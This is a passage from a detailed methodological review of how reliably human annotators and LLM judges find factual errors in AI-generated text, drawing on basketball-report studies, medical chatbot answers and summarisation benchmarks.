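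Finer categories lower agreement too. In HalluTruthQA-4K, kappa was 0.92 for whether an answer contained an error, 0.86 for the broad type of error and 0.80 for the specific type. A single overall score can therefore fail to show that annotators agree more about which answers are wrong than about what is wrong with them.

A source text should help annotators agree, because they don't have to decide which evidence to trust. Most published scores probably benefit from this, as Schmidtová and colleagues found only seven papers that judged texts against outside knowledge. But agreement can be low even with a source, as in TRIVIA+, where kappa was only 0.46 for the document-based answers. Rare errors can't explain the low score, because the researchers deliberately chose answers that differed from the human-written ones, and about 35% of the answers in the final dataset were wrong.

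Expertise and instructions are harder to separate, since experts usually need less explanation of the subject. Liu and colleagues had people correct errors in answers about topics such as history and art. Participants without a computer science background, most of whom had studied humanities, deleted 25% more text as wrong than those with one. Liu and colleagues suggest that knowing the subject helped this group more than technical skill would have. Giving participants GPT-4o instead of Google made no significant difference to how much they deleted or how long they took.

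Crowdworkers can do well with clear categories. *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (2021), which tested summarisation systems long since superseded, reports "near perfect agreement with experts" for crowdworkers who used a detailed list of error types. This doesn't measure how well individual crowdworkers agree with each other. In many other studies, readers can't tell how clear the instructions were. Of the 64 evaluations that Schmidtová and colleagues surveyed, only six provided examples for annotators, and only about a third reported any quality checks, such as a pilot study or training.

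The studies differ in so many ways that comparisons within a study are more informative than comparisons between rows of the table. RAGTruth provides reasonable evidence that people agree more about whole responses than about spans. But the table doesn't show that RAGTruth's annotators were more careful than TRIVIA+'s, or that Arabic answers are easier to check than English ones.

### Correcting answers instead of marking errors

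Liu and colleagues tested whether people check more thoroughly if they have to correct a text. They gave 150 Chinese answers from Mu-SHROOM to 40 participants, who edited them in a word processor that recorded every change. Four people corrected each answer, two with Google and two with GPT-4o. The instructions were to keep the original structure and style and to change only what was necessary. Liu and colleagues treated every deleted token as one the participant considered wrong, and compared these tokens with the spans Mu-SHROOM's annotators had marked in the same answers.

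| Share of annotators required | Tokens per answer, marking spans | Tokens per answer, correcting |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 195 | 269 |
| 75% | 87 | 226 |
| 100% | 30 | 157 |

Correcting answers led people to reject more text than marking spans did, especially when Liu and colleagues required everyone to agree. Of the text rejected at the 50% threshold, everyone rejected 58% when correcting and 15% when marking. Percentage agreement on tokens was 76% for correcting and 46% for marking.

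The difference may arise because someone who marks a span can highlight a suspicious phrase and move on, while someone who corrects it has to look up the right answer and write a sentence that makes sense. In Mu-SHROOM, annotators sometimes marked only part of a word or left out a percent sign next to other marked text. In one answer, all four people making corrections deleted a run of obvious nonsense, but some of those marking spans left parts of it unmarked.

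However, the two groups differed in more than their task. The people marking spans could use only Wikipedia, while those correcting answers could use Google or GPT-4o. Up to six people marked each answer but only four corrected it, and unanimous agreement is harder to reach in a larger group. A fair test would assign similar people to the two tasks at random and give everyone the same tools.

The number of deleted tokens is also a poor measure of the number of errors. One answer gave David Sandberg's first film as *Sex, Lies, and Videotape* and added a sentence about its prize at Cannes. A participant replaced the title and year with those of *Lights Out* and deleted the sentence about the prize. The original film did win that prize, but the sentence no longer belonged in the answer. Removing it added many deleted tokens to the count without correcting a separate mistake.

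The 46% agreement for marking spans is also suspiciously low. If annotators marked tokens at random, all at the same rate, any two would agree on at least half the tokens on average. Liu and colleagues calculated the 46% from published data on the share of annotators who marked each token. Either the annotators differed greatly in how much they marked, or the calculation understates their agreement. The experiment is a good reason to try correction as a checking method, but it doesn't establish how many more errors people find that way.

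### Counting errors without marking them

A simpler task is to count the wrong facts in a passage without marking them. Puduppully and Lapata used this task in 2021 to compare systems that wrote basketball and baseball reports. Crowdworkers received a table of game statistics, a guide to its abbreviations and a few sentences from a report. They counted the facts the table supported and those it contradicted. Three people checked each passage, and alpha was 0.44 for supported facts and 0.42 for contradicted ones.

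In *Unveiling NLG Human-Evaluation Reproducibility*, Watson and Gkatzia (2023) repeated the basketball part with the same interface and instructions. They recruited 167 crowdworkers for 300 tasks and reran 121 tasks because workers failed attention checks. Alpha fell to −0.12 for supported facts and 0.12 for contradicted ones, so agreement was close to chance.

The repeat also did not reproduce the main result about contradicted facts. In the original study, Puduppully and Lapata's system averaged 0.27 contradicted facts per passage, significantly fewer than two rival systems with 0.67 and 0.91. In the repeat, the three systems averaged between 1.53 and 1.90, with no significant differences. Unlike in the cross-domain study, averaging many people's counts did not make the comparison between systems reliable.

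The counts for human-written stories show how unstable the method is. In *A bad way to measure hallucination*, Reiter compares them with an estimate from a more careful study of the same collection. That study found 1.58 errors per story, so if a story has about 12 sentences, a four-sentence passage should contain about 0.5.

| Who counted | Alpha for contradicted facts | Average errors in human-written passages |
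|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers, original study | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| Crowdworkers, repeat by Watson and Gkatzia | 0.12 | 1.53 |
| Academics, smaller study by Watson and Gkatzia | 0.56 | 0.06 |

A second team that repeated the experiment with crowdworkers got an average of 0.66. The highest average is more than twenty times the lowest, even though the people counting had essentially the same task.

The academics in the table were 17 colleagues and students. Two of them checked each of 20 passages from basketball and baseball reports. They agreed with each other much more than the crowdworkers in the repeat did, and they failed no attention checks. Yet their average for errors in human-written basketball stories was only about an eighth of Reiter's estimate. That average comes from two passages, which may have contained few errors. The academics may also have overlooked the same errors.

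Reiter suspects that many crowdworkers were careless or unsure what counted as an error. According to one of the sentences, the Warriors pulled away from the Nuggets late in a game by outscoring them 42–25 in the final 12 minutes. The score in that period was actually 25–25, and the Warriors lost. Reiter counts three errors: the score, the claim that the Warriors outscored the Nuggets, and the claim that they pulled away. Someone who checks only the numbers would count one. Watson and Gkatzia's participants also said they were unsure what a "fact" was, and many disagreed with the original researchers' view that the task required no knowledge of the sport.

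Reiter recommends having annotators mark the errors and then counting the marks. If annotators give only a count, nobody can check which errors they had in mind or whether they were right.

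## What does one annotator miss that three would find?

Researchers at the University of Aberdeen studied this question in most detail. They had three people mark the errors in 90 computer-written basketball reports, then listed the errors that at least two of the three had marked. Each annotator found between 82% and 87% of the listed errors, and any two together found at least 96%. These figures are probably too high, because the list came from the annotators' own marks. A stricter count from the same data gives 66% to 73% for one annotator. The true share probably lies between these estimates, unless all three annotators missed many errors.

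### Choosing and paying the annotators

Thomson and Reiter recruited annotators through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. At first, some workers spent little time on the reports and submitted poor annotations or none. The researchers then limited the task to workers with a US bachelor's degree and a high reliability rating from Amazon, and gave them a test. To pass, applicants had to find at least 14 of the 20 errors in a report the researchers had already checked. The researchers didn't set the pass mark higher because some errors were matters of opinion, such as whether a team "dominated".

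Eighteen people took the test. Ten made no effort, four tried but failed, and one passed but did no further work. The remaining three, all men aged 30 to 60 who regularly watched or played basketball, passed and stayed. The results therefore come from carefully selected annotators, and typical crowdworkers would probably miss more.

In 2020, the three annotators each checked the same 21 reports, which averaged 289 words. Three programs that predate today's chatbots generated seven reports each. The reference list recorded 418 errors in the reports, about 20 per report. The same annotators later checked another 69 reports from these programs.

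Each annotator earned $8 per report, or roughly $20 an hour, and Amazon charged a 20% fee. One annotator cost $9.60 per report and three cost $28.80, which Thomson and Reiter round to about $30 including the screening test. A researcher also spent 30 minutes combining the three sets of marks. Using one annotator saves most of that time, since there is only one set.

Reiter recommends three annotators because any one person sometimes overlooks an error or makes another mistake. A researcher combined their marks by majority vote, using some judgement to decide which marks referred to the same error. If one annotator corrected a player's name and another corrected the statistics, as in the Lou Williams example, the researcher counted this as one error found by two people and listed the simpler correction.

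Thomson and Reiter also tried five annotators. They say this "did not have much impact on results" and cost considerably more, but they give no figures. The extra annotators may have found few new errors, or the majority vote may have discarded the ones they found, since with five annotators an error needs three marks instead of two.

### What the kappa of 0.79 leaves out

For the first 21 reports, Thomson and Reiter give a Fleiss' kappa of 0.79 for agreement on the type of error. They calculated it after correcting marks that broke their instructions, such as a wrong day of the week marked as a "word" error instead of a "name" error. Their detailed counts also show how often one of the three annotators left a listed error unmarked.

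| Type of error | Errors on the list | Marked by only two annotators | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 184 | 42 | 23% |
| Name | 105 | 21 | 20% |
| Word | 80 | 27 | 34% |
| Context | 19 | 9 | 47% |
| Not checkable, or other | 9 | 4 | 44% |
| No majority for any type | 21 | 14 | 67% |
| All | 418 | 117 | 28% |

One annotator had no mark for 117 of the 418 errors. Kappa recalculated from these counts is 0.79 if the missing marks are left out, but 0.58 if "no error" counts as a label. Even the lower figure excludes errors that only one person noticed, because they never reached the list. The published kappa shows that annotators who noticed the same error usually agreed on its type, but it doesn't show how many errors each annotator missed.

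By the same counts, the average annotator found 91% of the listed errors. The average could not have been below 67%, though, because the list includes only errors that at least two of the three annotators marked.

### Recall against the annotators' own list

Thomson, Reiter and Sundararajan (2023), in the journal article that Reiter's blog post summarises, calculated recall and precision for all 90 reports. They began by checking the reference list, which had 1,836 errors. For 1,040 of these, all three annotators had marked the same words and chosen the same category, so the researchers assumed the marks were right. Four people reviewed the other 796 errors and every mark that was not on the list, looking at each mark in its sentence to decide whether it showed a real error.

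At least three of the four reviewers accepted 759 of the 796 listed errors. The researchers removed the other 37, which left 1,799 errors overall. However, three of the reviewers were the original annotators, because two other recruits withdrew before starting. They didn't see which marks were their own, but an annotator who misunderstood a basketball term the first time would probably misunderstand it again, so the review is better at catching slips than shared misconceptions.

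The article calls the annotators T1, T2 and T3.

| Marks counted | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| T1 alone | 81.7% | 96.7% |
| T2 alone | 87.3% | 97.9% |
| T3 alone | 82.2% | 91.6% |
| Union of two annotators | 95.8–97.8% | not reported |
| Only marks that both of two annotators made | 67.8–73.7% | 98.6–99.5% |
| Majority of three | 90.1% | not reported |
| Union of three | 99.8% | not reported |
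| Only marks that all three made | 61.3% | 99.9% |

The precision figures suggest that false alarms were a small problem. Even T3, who marked the most errors, was right more than nine times out of ten. With annotators this precise, the main reason to add a second one is to find more errors.

The majority of three has a recall of only 90.1%, even though the list itself came from a majority vote. The article doesn't give its rule for matching marks to the list, but judging from its counts, annotators seem to have received credit only for marking exactly the listed words. All three annotators marked identical words 1,106 times, which is almost the same as 61.3% of 1,799 (1,103). For nearly 10% of the listed errors, only one annotator's mark matched the list, although the researcher had judged that at least two people noticed the problem. Under that rule, someone who marked a player's statistics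 when the list had the name would get no credit, which would make individual recall look too low.

A bigger problem is that the rule for listing errors makes recall look too high, especially for pairs. An error entered the list only if at least two of the three annotators supported it. Any pair leaves out only one annotator, so each listed error must have been noticed by at least one member of the pair. If annotators always marked the same words for the same error, every pair would have a recall of 100%, no matter how many real errors they missed. This weakens the conclusion Thomson, Reiter and Sundararajan draw from the table, that two annotators are likely to find most of the errors in a text.

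For example, suppose some reports contain 100 errors and each of three annotators finds a random half of them. If the list of errors includes only those marked by at least two annotators, it will contain about 50. Any two annotators will together have found everything on the list, so their measured recall is 100%, even though they found only about 75 of the 100 errors. A single annotator's measured recall would be about 75% instead of the true 50%.

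The recall of 96% to 98% for pairs is weak evidence that two people find nearly everything, because it is mostly a result of how the researchers built the list. The individual figures are more informative, but they also leave out errors that only one person found and errors that nobody found.

### A stricter count

The article also reports how often annotators marked identical words, so their overlap can be calculated without relying on the majority vote. T1 made 1,753 marks, and T2 marked the same words in 1,298 of those cases, or 74%. The article doesn't give this percentage or those for the other five comparisons, which are all calculated the same way from its counts.

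| Original marks | Repeated by T1 | Repeated by T2 | Repeated by T3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1's 1,753 marks | – | 74% | 71% |
| T2's 1,801 marks | 72% | – | 75% |
| T3's 2,049 marks | 61% | 66% | – |

Each annotator repeated between 61% and 75% of another's marks. These figures understate recall for two reasons. Some of the original marks were wrong, particularly T3's, so the others were right not to repeat them. More importantly, an error counts as missed if the second annotator caught it but marked even slightly different words.

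The three annotators marked 2,814 different stretches of words, of which 1,131 were marked by only one of them. Going by the precision figures, the researchers accepted about 930 of the 1,131 as real errors after the review. Since a mark needed three votes out of four to be accepted, at least one of the two annotators who hadn't made it must have voted for it. So the other two had mostly overlooked the error or marked it in another way, rather than both thinking the text was correct.

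About 2,580 different marks counted as correct. The next table shows recall against the reference list beside the share of those marks that one, two or three annotators made. The last column is again calculated from the article's counts.

| Annotators | Recall against the reference list | Share of all correct marks |
|---|---|---|
| One | 82–87% | 66–73% |
| Two, union | 96–98% | 84–91% |
| Three, majority vote | 90% | 64% |
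| Three, union | 99.8% | 100% by definition |

The last column understates recall because it counts an error twice if two annotators marked it differently. The article doesn't report how many of the marks made by only one annotator were new errors and how many were different versions of errors already on the list, so it's hard to tell how much a third annotator adds. The gain is 2 to 4 percentage points when recall is measured against the reference list, and 9 to 16 points as a share of all correct marks.

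How T3 compares with T1 depends on what is counted. T3 made about 1,880 correct marks and T1 roughly 1,700, but the two had almost the same recall against the reference list. Like annotator C in the Grizzlies example, T3 probably found some errors that nobody else marked. T3 may also have marked some of the same errors as the others, but in an unusual way.

Annotators often seem to have missed errors through inattention, and few of the missing marks seem to come from differences of opinion. The four reviewers also said whether they thought other annotators might disagree with their verdict. For 697 of the 796 listed errors they reviewed, all four expected no disagreement, so most of these errors were clear once someone pointed them out.

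### Errors the researchers planted

A better test of recall uses errors whose locations the researchers already know. Thomson, Reiter and Sundararajan ran one while checking 40 basketball reports by human writers. They expected few errors and worried that annotators would become complacent, so they planted 355 mistakes, about nine per report. They replaced players with teammates, changed numbers by up to about 30%, and swapped words for their opposites, such as "win" for "loss". Five annotators took part, and three checked each report.

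Of the planted errors, 94% were found by at least two annotators. This figure avoids the circularity problem, because the planted errors counted whether or not anyone noticed them. A majority vote would still have left out about 21 simple mistakes.

The article doesn't report how many planted errors each person found. If the annotators were equally good and missed errors independently, each would have found about 85% for the majority to find 94%. That is close to the 82% to 87% that T1, T2 and T3 scored against their own list, so those figures may be about right for simple errors.

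These results may not hold for harder errors. The researchers avoided planting errors with several possible corrections, and none of the planted errors involved a true statement that was misleading in context. Annotators also had something to find in almost every paragraph. They might pay less attention to a text with only one or two mistakes, but the experiment didn't test this.

The annotators also found 63 errors that the human writers had made, not counting statements they couldn't check. One writer gave a player 43 minutes on court instead of 34. Reiter used the resulting estimate of 1.58 errors per human-written story to judge the crowdworkers' counts. The real number is probably higher, because the estimate includes only errors that at least two annotators noticed.

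### Average error counts over three rounds

The same annotators checked the 90 computer-written reports in three rounds, with different reports in each. In *The Accuracy Evaluation Shared Task as a Retrospective Reproduction Study*, Thomson and Reiter (2022) compared the average number of listed errors per report across rounds.

| | July 2020 | January 2021 | March 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of reports | 21 | 39 | 30 |
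| All errors | 19.6 | 20.6 | 20.7 |
| Errors by the "conditional copy" program | 21.6 | 25.5 | 26.6 |
| Errors by the "document plan" program | 21.9 | 17.8 | 18.9 |
| Errors by the "hierarchical encoder" program | 15.4 | 18.4 | 16.7 |
| Wrong names | 5.3 | 5.3 | 7.1 |
| Wrong words | 4.4 | 6.2 | 4.7 |
| Statements annotators could not check | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.3 |

The overall average hardly changed, but the results for individual programs did. In the first round, the conditional copy and document plan programs had almost the same number of errors. In the next two, conditional copy had nearly eight more per report than document plan. A researcher who stopped after the first round would have missed this difference.

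Part of the variation may come from the texts. Each program contributed only 7 to 13 reports per round, so the few reports with 50 or more errors can easily shift a program's average. The researchers also clarified their instructions between rounds, including those for statements that annotators couldn't check, which may help explain why this category grew.

The overall average would be just as stable if the same three people always overlooked a fifth of the errors, so its stability doesn't show that they found nearly all of them. Thomson and Reiter suggest repeating all three rounds with different annotators and comparing the errors they find. This would show how much the list of errors depends on the annotators, although someone would still have to decide when two different marks refer to the same error.

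### When the researchers used one annotator

Three annotators per report are too expensive for many projects, so the Aberdeen group invited other teams to develop cheaper methods and sometimes used one annotator themselves. In 2020, Reiter and Thomson offered to accept extra training texts checked by only one person, citing the expense of three annotators and the high agreement between annotators. But that agreement was mainly about the type of error, so it only weakly supported relying on one person to find the errors.

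In *Enhancing factualness and controllability of Data-to-Text Generation via data Views and constraints*, Thomson, Rebuffel and colleagues (2023) compared seven systems on 35 basketball games, for a total of 245 texts. They used one annotator per text, citing the high recall and precision of individual annotators, and chose to spend the money on more texts. At $8 per text plus a 20% fee, the checking would cost about $2,350 with one annotator per text and about $7,050 with three.

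Each annotator checked five texts from every system, so someone who overlooked many errors would lower the counts for all seven systems, not just one. This made the comparison between systems fairer, although the overlooked errors were still missing from the counts.

In *Input Matters*, Sundararajan, Sripada and Reiter (2025) asked two models from 2024, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, to summarise basketball games from a list of every play. One of the researchers checked all 180 summaries and marked 3,312 errors. A second annotator independently checked nine of the summaries. Each summary took 30 to 60 minutes to check, and another eligible annotator withdrew because of the time involved.

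In those nine summaries, the two annotators marked 188 errors between them.

| Type of error | Marked by at least one | Marked by both | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 112 | 108 | 96% |
| Name | 21 | 15 | 71% |
| Wrong word that can be checked | 23 | 13 | 57% |
| Unsupported opinion, such as "pivotal moment" | 13 | 4 | 31% |
| Context | 9 | 6 | 67% |
| Not checkable, or other | 10 | 5 | 50% |
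| All | 188 | 151 | 80% |

One annotator marked 161 of the 188 errors (86%) and the other marked 178 (95%). Nobody reviewed the marks that only one of them made, so some may be false alarms. The total also leaves out errors that both overlooked, and it may count the same error twice because two marks were treated as one error only if they matched exactly.

Overall agreement was high largely because 60% of the errors were wrong numbers, which annotators can usually check directly against the game data. Of the 76 errors of other types, both annotators marked only 43 (57%), while one marked 70% and the other 87%. If these proportions hold elsewhere, a single annotator would miss a larger share of the errors in texts with few numbers.

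## How many errors do annotators miss in long chatbot answers?

In Cecil and Freedman's study of medical answers, a single annotator found only about a fifth of the errors on the final reference list, compared with 82% to 87% in the Aberdeen basketball study. An LLM judge found 71% to 80%, but it missed errors that people caught. The annotators' true recall may be somewhat higher, because the reviewers who settled the list seem to have defined errors broadly.

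### How the researchers built the list of errors

The MDHJudgments dataset contains 541 answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. Two open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 32B, wrote 401 of the answers. GPT-4.1 wrote the other 140 with instructions to slip in a factual error, so the number of errors in the dataset does not measure how often current chatbots are wrong.

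Cecil and Freedman split the answers at line breaks, which gave about eight sections per answer. Many sections were only headings, but 2,161 contained a factual claim. Twenty people did the first check: six AI researchers, six students training for medical professions and eight medical experts. The researchers and students had to look up at least one source per answer, while the experts could rely on their own knowledge.

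The instructions include an example of the kind of error to look for. A chatbot advises killing a parasite in pork by freezing the meat for 6 days at 20°F, 12 days at 10°F or 20 days at 5°F. Each number looks plausible, but the times make no sense together, because colder meat should need less time.

At least two annotators read 1,741 of the sections with claims. They disagreed about 402 of these sections and agreed that there was an error in only six cases. GPT-5 then checked every section as an LLM judge, with instructions that errors were fairly rare and that it should be very confident before reporting one.

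Adjudicators reviewed 834 sections:

- 402 on which the annotators disagreed
- 389 that only the LLM judge had flagged
- 35 where GPT-4.1 had probably inserted an error but neither the annotators nor the judge had found it
- 8 that annotators had flagged without any disagreement among themselves, but the judge had not

Cecil and Freedman recruited two groups of adjudicators through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. The first group was 21 medical experts, paid $130 an hour, who judged sections from their own knowledge. The second was 156 fact-checkers, paid $30 an hour, who had to search for evidence. Both groups reviewed all 834 sections. The medical experts found errors in 692 (83%) and the fact-checkers in 596 (71%). By the medical experts' count, about a third of all sections with claims were wrong, although only a tenth of the first annotators' labels were "error".

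### What one annotator found, and what the LLM judge found

Each group's verdicts went into a separate reference list. Both lists also include the sections on which all the first annotators and the LLM judge agreed, with the agreed label. They leave out sections on which two adjudicators from the same group disagreed.

| Reference list | Who is scored | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled by medical experts | one annotator | 87% | 21% |
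| | LLM judge | 90% | 71% |
| Settled by fact-checkers | one annotator | 75% | 20% |
| | LLM judge | 90% | 80% |

As in the basketball study, annotators were usually right when they marked an error, and their main weakness was missing errors. Many of the missed errors mattered. In 35% of their initial judgments, the medical experts said the section contained incorrect information that would hinder the patient's actions or understanding.

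Medical training did not lead to higher recall. Of the errors on the medical experts' list, the AI researchers found 37%, the students 22% and the first-pass medical experts 12%. The experts may have missed more because they didn't have to look anything up. But the groups read different sections, and the students, who did have to look up a source, still found a smaller share than the researchers.

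The LLM judge found more errors than any of the three groups, but it could not replace them. The adjudicating medical experts found errors in 173 sections where the judge had found none, and they were reviewing most of those sections because an annotator had flagged them.

### Why the same judge can look useless or accurate

Without adjudication, a researcher might have kept only the sections on which all the first annotators agreed. That would leave 1,339 sections, only six of them labeled as errors. Measured against these labels, the LLM judge has a recall of 83% (five of the six errors) but a precision of only 2%, so almost everything it flagged counts as a false alarm.

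After adjudication, the precision of the same verdicts is 90%. Most of the apparent false alarms were sections in which the adjudicators found an error that every annotator had missed. A company that tested its error detector on the unanimous labels might well have rejected a good one.

The 90% is probably a little too favourable because the judge helped to build the list. Whenever it flagged a section that the annotators had passed, an adjudicator reviewed the section and could add it to the list. A different detector gets no such review, so any new error it finds counts as a false alarm. Cecil and Freedman measured this effect by running the same prompt nine more times with GPT-5 and nine times with Gemini 3.5 Flash. The figures below are medians of nine runs.

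| LLM judge | Precision | Recall, medical experts' list | Recall, fact-checkers' list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-5 run | 90% | 71% | 80% |
| New GPT-5 runs | 81–82% | 67% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash runs | 81–83% | 59% | 65% |

Even the lowest of these recall figures is almost three times that of an individual annotator.

### How far to trust the adjudicators

The adjudicators often disagreed. Two medical experts reviewed 114 of the sections and gave the same verdict on 81% of them, but alpha was only 0.05. Both found an error in 90 sections and agreed that there was none in only two. When one expert found no error in a section, the other usually found one. Pairs of fact-checkers agreed on 67% of 203 sections, with an alpha of about 0.15.

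The two groups also reached different verdicts on about a quarter of the sections. One answer said Rocky Mountain spotted fever, an infection spread by ticks, can cause long-term fatigue and dizziness. A fact-checker found no mention of this on the websites of major clinics and treated it as a fabrication, but a medical expert accepted it as a possible complication for some people. Most sections had only one adjudicator from each group, so many of the labels on either list might have been different with another adjudicator.

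The adjudicators may also have accepted too many errors, because they knew that earlier reviewers had noticed problems and they read those reviewers' comments. But comments can also help experts notice errors they missed. A medical expert at first saw nothing wrong with an answer that listed both Crohn's disease and ulcerative colitis as causes of greasy stools. After reading the LLM judge's comment that ulcerative colitis doesn't usually cause them, the expert wrote, "I was initially wrong."

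But the medical experts had little protection against mistaken but persuasive comments. They did not have to do any research, and if they had passed a section or felt unable to judge it, the next question asked for their verdict "assuming the comments are correct". The share of their judgments that were "error" rose from 65% before that question to 85% after it. The experts ended up judging almost every section they had felt unable to judge without research to be an error.

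This probably inflated the list, but it can't explain most of the low recall. If none of the errors added at this step were real and the first annotators had missed all of them, removing them would shorten the medical experts' list by about a quarter and raise an annotator's recall from 21% to roughly 27%. The real effect could be somewhat larger, because experts could also change their first answer after reading the comments.

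Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, asked specialists to check claims in AI-written research reports from their own fields, with 143 claims with known answers hidden among the rest. The specialists first worked alone and then reviewed an AI agent's verdicts and evidence. The agent's advice led them to correct 32 wrong answers and to change 4 right answers to wrong ones. In another 19 cases, they kept a correct answer although the agent was wrong. This suggests that reading a model's reasons does more good than harm, at least when reviewers compare the evidence instead of assuming that the model is right.

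Another objection is that the medical experts who adjudicated used a broader definition of error than the annotators. Under their instructions, the annotators did not need to verify references, and missing information did not count as an error in a section. The experts' instructions said that a reference to a nonexistent publication could be a minor error. Of the sections the experts judged wrong, 21% had a comment about citations and 22% had one about missing information.

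That makes the list longer but doesn't necessarily lower recall, because many annotators reported bad citations anyway. Citations came up in 29% of the AI researchers' comments and 28% of the students', but in only 16% of the LLM judge's. Taking citation errors off the list would therefore remove many that annotators had found, as well as some they had missed.

Finally, the adjudicators saw only sections with some sign of an error. They did not review the other 1,327 sections with claims, so the list omits any errors there that both the annotators and the judge overlooked. This makes everyone's recall look too high. Reviewing some of those sections would also have provided a comparison group, showing how often the adjudicators reported errors in text that nobody had questioned.

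When one annotator labelled a section as an error, a second annotator did so only 23% of the time. This figure doesn't depend on the adjudicators. Most of the flagged sections did contain errors, by either group's verdict, so annotators must have missed many errors.

### Ratings of whole answers

The annotators also rated each answer as a whole on a three-point scale, with higher ratings for more accurate answers. Collecting only these ratings would save researchers time, but they were only loosely related to the errors in an answer. The correlation between an answer's average rating and its share of wrong sections was −0.39, so the ratings account for about 15% of the variation in that share.

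Most answers with at least three sections and a perfect average rating contained an error, and in several of them more than half the sections were wrong. When every section of a very short answer was wrong, the most common rating was still "fully accurate". The rating scale is only part of the problem, because the raters had missed most of the errors.

### Missing errors in other datasets

Cecil and Freedman re-checked part of MedExpert to see whether other medical labels have the same gaps. For *MedExpert* (2026), Yarmohammadi, DeLucia and colleagues had clinical experts annotate 540 chatbot answers about prenatal care and young adults' mental health. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) reports that the answers came from five models, including the now outdated Llama 2 Chat 7B.

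Medical experts adjudicated 124 sections on which the LLM judge and MedExpert's labels disagreed.

| Who had reported an error | Sections | Adjudicators saw an error |
|---|---|---|
| Only the LLM judge | 65 | 51 (78%) |
| Only MedExpert's annotators | 59 | 32 (54%) |

One of the 51 errors was the claim that mild bleeding is normal after amniocentesis, a test that takes fluid from the womb. The adjudicator considered this serious because bleeding is a reason to contact a doctor. The same answer also wrongly said that the patient's feet are in stirrups during the test, a mistake that is unlikely to harm anyone. MedExpert's annotators were mainly concerned with clinical harm, so they may have noticed some of the minor errors and left them unmarked.

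The 78% means only that the judge's extra reports were usually right by these adjudicators' standards. It is not the share of errors that MedExpert's annotators missed. The adjudicators also rejected nearly half of the errors that only the annotators had reported. For example, one annotator objected that a 20-week pregnancy scan can't detect every abnormality, but the answer had never claimed that it could.

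Labels for much shorter texts have gaps too. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) re-examined two collections of news summaries, QAGS-C (235 summaries) and SummEval (1,600). They gave every summary to two LLM judges, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and counted it as a conflict unless both judges agreed with the existing label. Two of the researchers then adjudicated all 41 conflicts in QAGS-C and the first 100 of the 242 in SummEval.

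| | QAGS-C | SummEval |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts adjudicated | 41 | 100 |
| Both LLM judges disagreed with the label | 21 | 63 |
| Of these, adjudicators sided with the judges | 15 (71%) | 55 (87%) |
| All labels changed from "correct" to "error" | 16 | 56 |
| All labels changed from "error" to "correct" | 6 | 22 |
| Agreement between the two adjudicators | 88% | 83% |

The adjudicators found more than twice as many missed errors as false alarms. In SummEval, a summary counted as correct only if three experts had all given it the top score for consistency with the article, so all three must have passed each of the 56 summaries in which the adjudicators saw an error.

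The adjudicators sided with Gemini in about three-quarters of the cases where it was the only LLM judge to disagree with the label, but with GPT-5 Mini in just 4 of 22 such cases. GPT-5 Mini had usually passed a summary that was labeled wrong and that Gemini also judged wrong.

These results probably favour the LLM judges. The adjudicators saw the judges' reasons and used their own definitions of hallucination. If they couldn't agree after discussion, a majority vote settled the label, and two of the five votes came from the judges. But the adjudicators agreed on most conflicts before any discussion, so the vote can have decided only a few labels.

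In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) counted individual errors. They started from DeFacto, a set of news summaries with annotators' explanations of the errors. One summary of a darts final called the losing player Australian. The article didn't give the player's nationality, but the annotator's explanation mentioned only an unsupported title, followed by "etc."

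Peisakhovsky and colleagues had a language model suggest additions to an existing list of errors, then reviewed the suggestions themselves. The list grew from 1,627 errors to 2,131, so the original had contained at most 76% of the errors. Of 500 summaries labelled as correct in DeFacto, 128 had at least one error. The reviewers dropped 181 summaries because they could not decide about some of the suggestions. When two reviewers checked the same 150 examples, they agreed on 88%.

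All these re-checks depend on someone's opinion of a model's suggestions. Planted errors avoid this problem, and Huang and colleagues had planted errors in 120 of their 143 hidden claims. Working alone, the specialists judged only 87 of the 143 correctly. They therefore caught between 53% and 73% of the planted errors, depending on how many of the 23 sound claims they judged correctly. The specialists had published research in the field and knew that their full payment depended on passing hidden tests.

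### Why annotators found more errors in basketball reports

The basketball and medical studies differ in several ways that affect recall.

| | Basketball reports | Medical answers |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per text | about 20 | about 1.3 wrong sections |
| Evidence | a website with each game's statistics | sources that annotators found themselves, or none |
| Choice of annotators | a test of finding errors | professional background |
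| Errors on the reference list | those that at least two of three annotators noticed | also those that only one annotator or the LLM judge noticed |
| Recall of one annotator | 82–87% | 20–21% |
| Chance that a second annotator repeats a mark | 61–75% | 23% |

Part of the gap in recall comes from how the reference lists were compiled. The basketball study left out any error that only one person noticed, so missing such an error didn't lower anyone's recall. The medical study's list included most of these errors, plus hundreds that no annotator had noticed.

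The gap is still large in the last row of the table, which doesn't depend on either list. It would probably be larger if the studies had used the same matching rule. A basketball annotator had to mark the same words to repeat someone's mark, whereas a medical annotator only had to flag the same section, even for a different reason. The basketball annotators therefore really did find a larger share of the errors.

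One likely reason is that basketball errors were so common, about one every 15 words, that annotators had constant reminders to stay alert. The medical annotators were told to expect that many, if not most, sections would be accurate, and someone who has just read several correct paragraphs may start to skim.

Reiter and colleagues also gave the basketball annotators links to the statistics for each game, and most statements were either right or wrong according to those pages. To keep the work manageable, Thomson and Reiter told annotators not to look back more than four games, and statements that needed older data went into a separate category. A medical annotator, by contrast, had to find a suitable source, decide whether to trust it and work out whether it contradicted the answer. Even the adjudicating medical experts said in 12% of their judgments that they would need to do more research.

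Screening probably helped too, because the basketball annotators' qualifying test excluded people who would have missed most errors. Thomson and Reiter also checked the first 21 reports themselves to make sure that the annotators were finding a similar number of errors. The annotators in the medical study had relevant training or experience, but the medical experts' 12% recall suggests that this does not guarantee careful checking.

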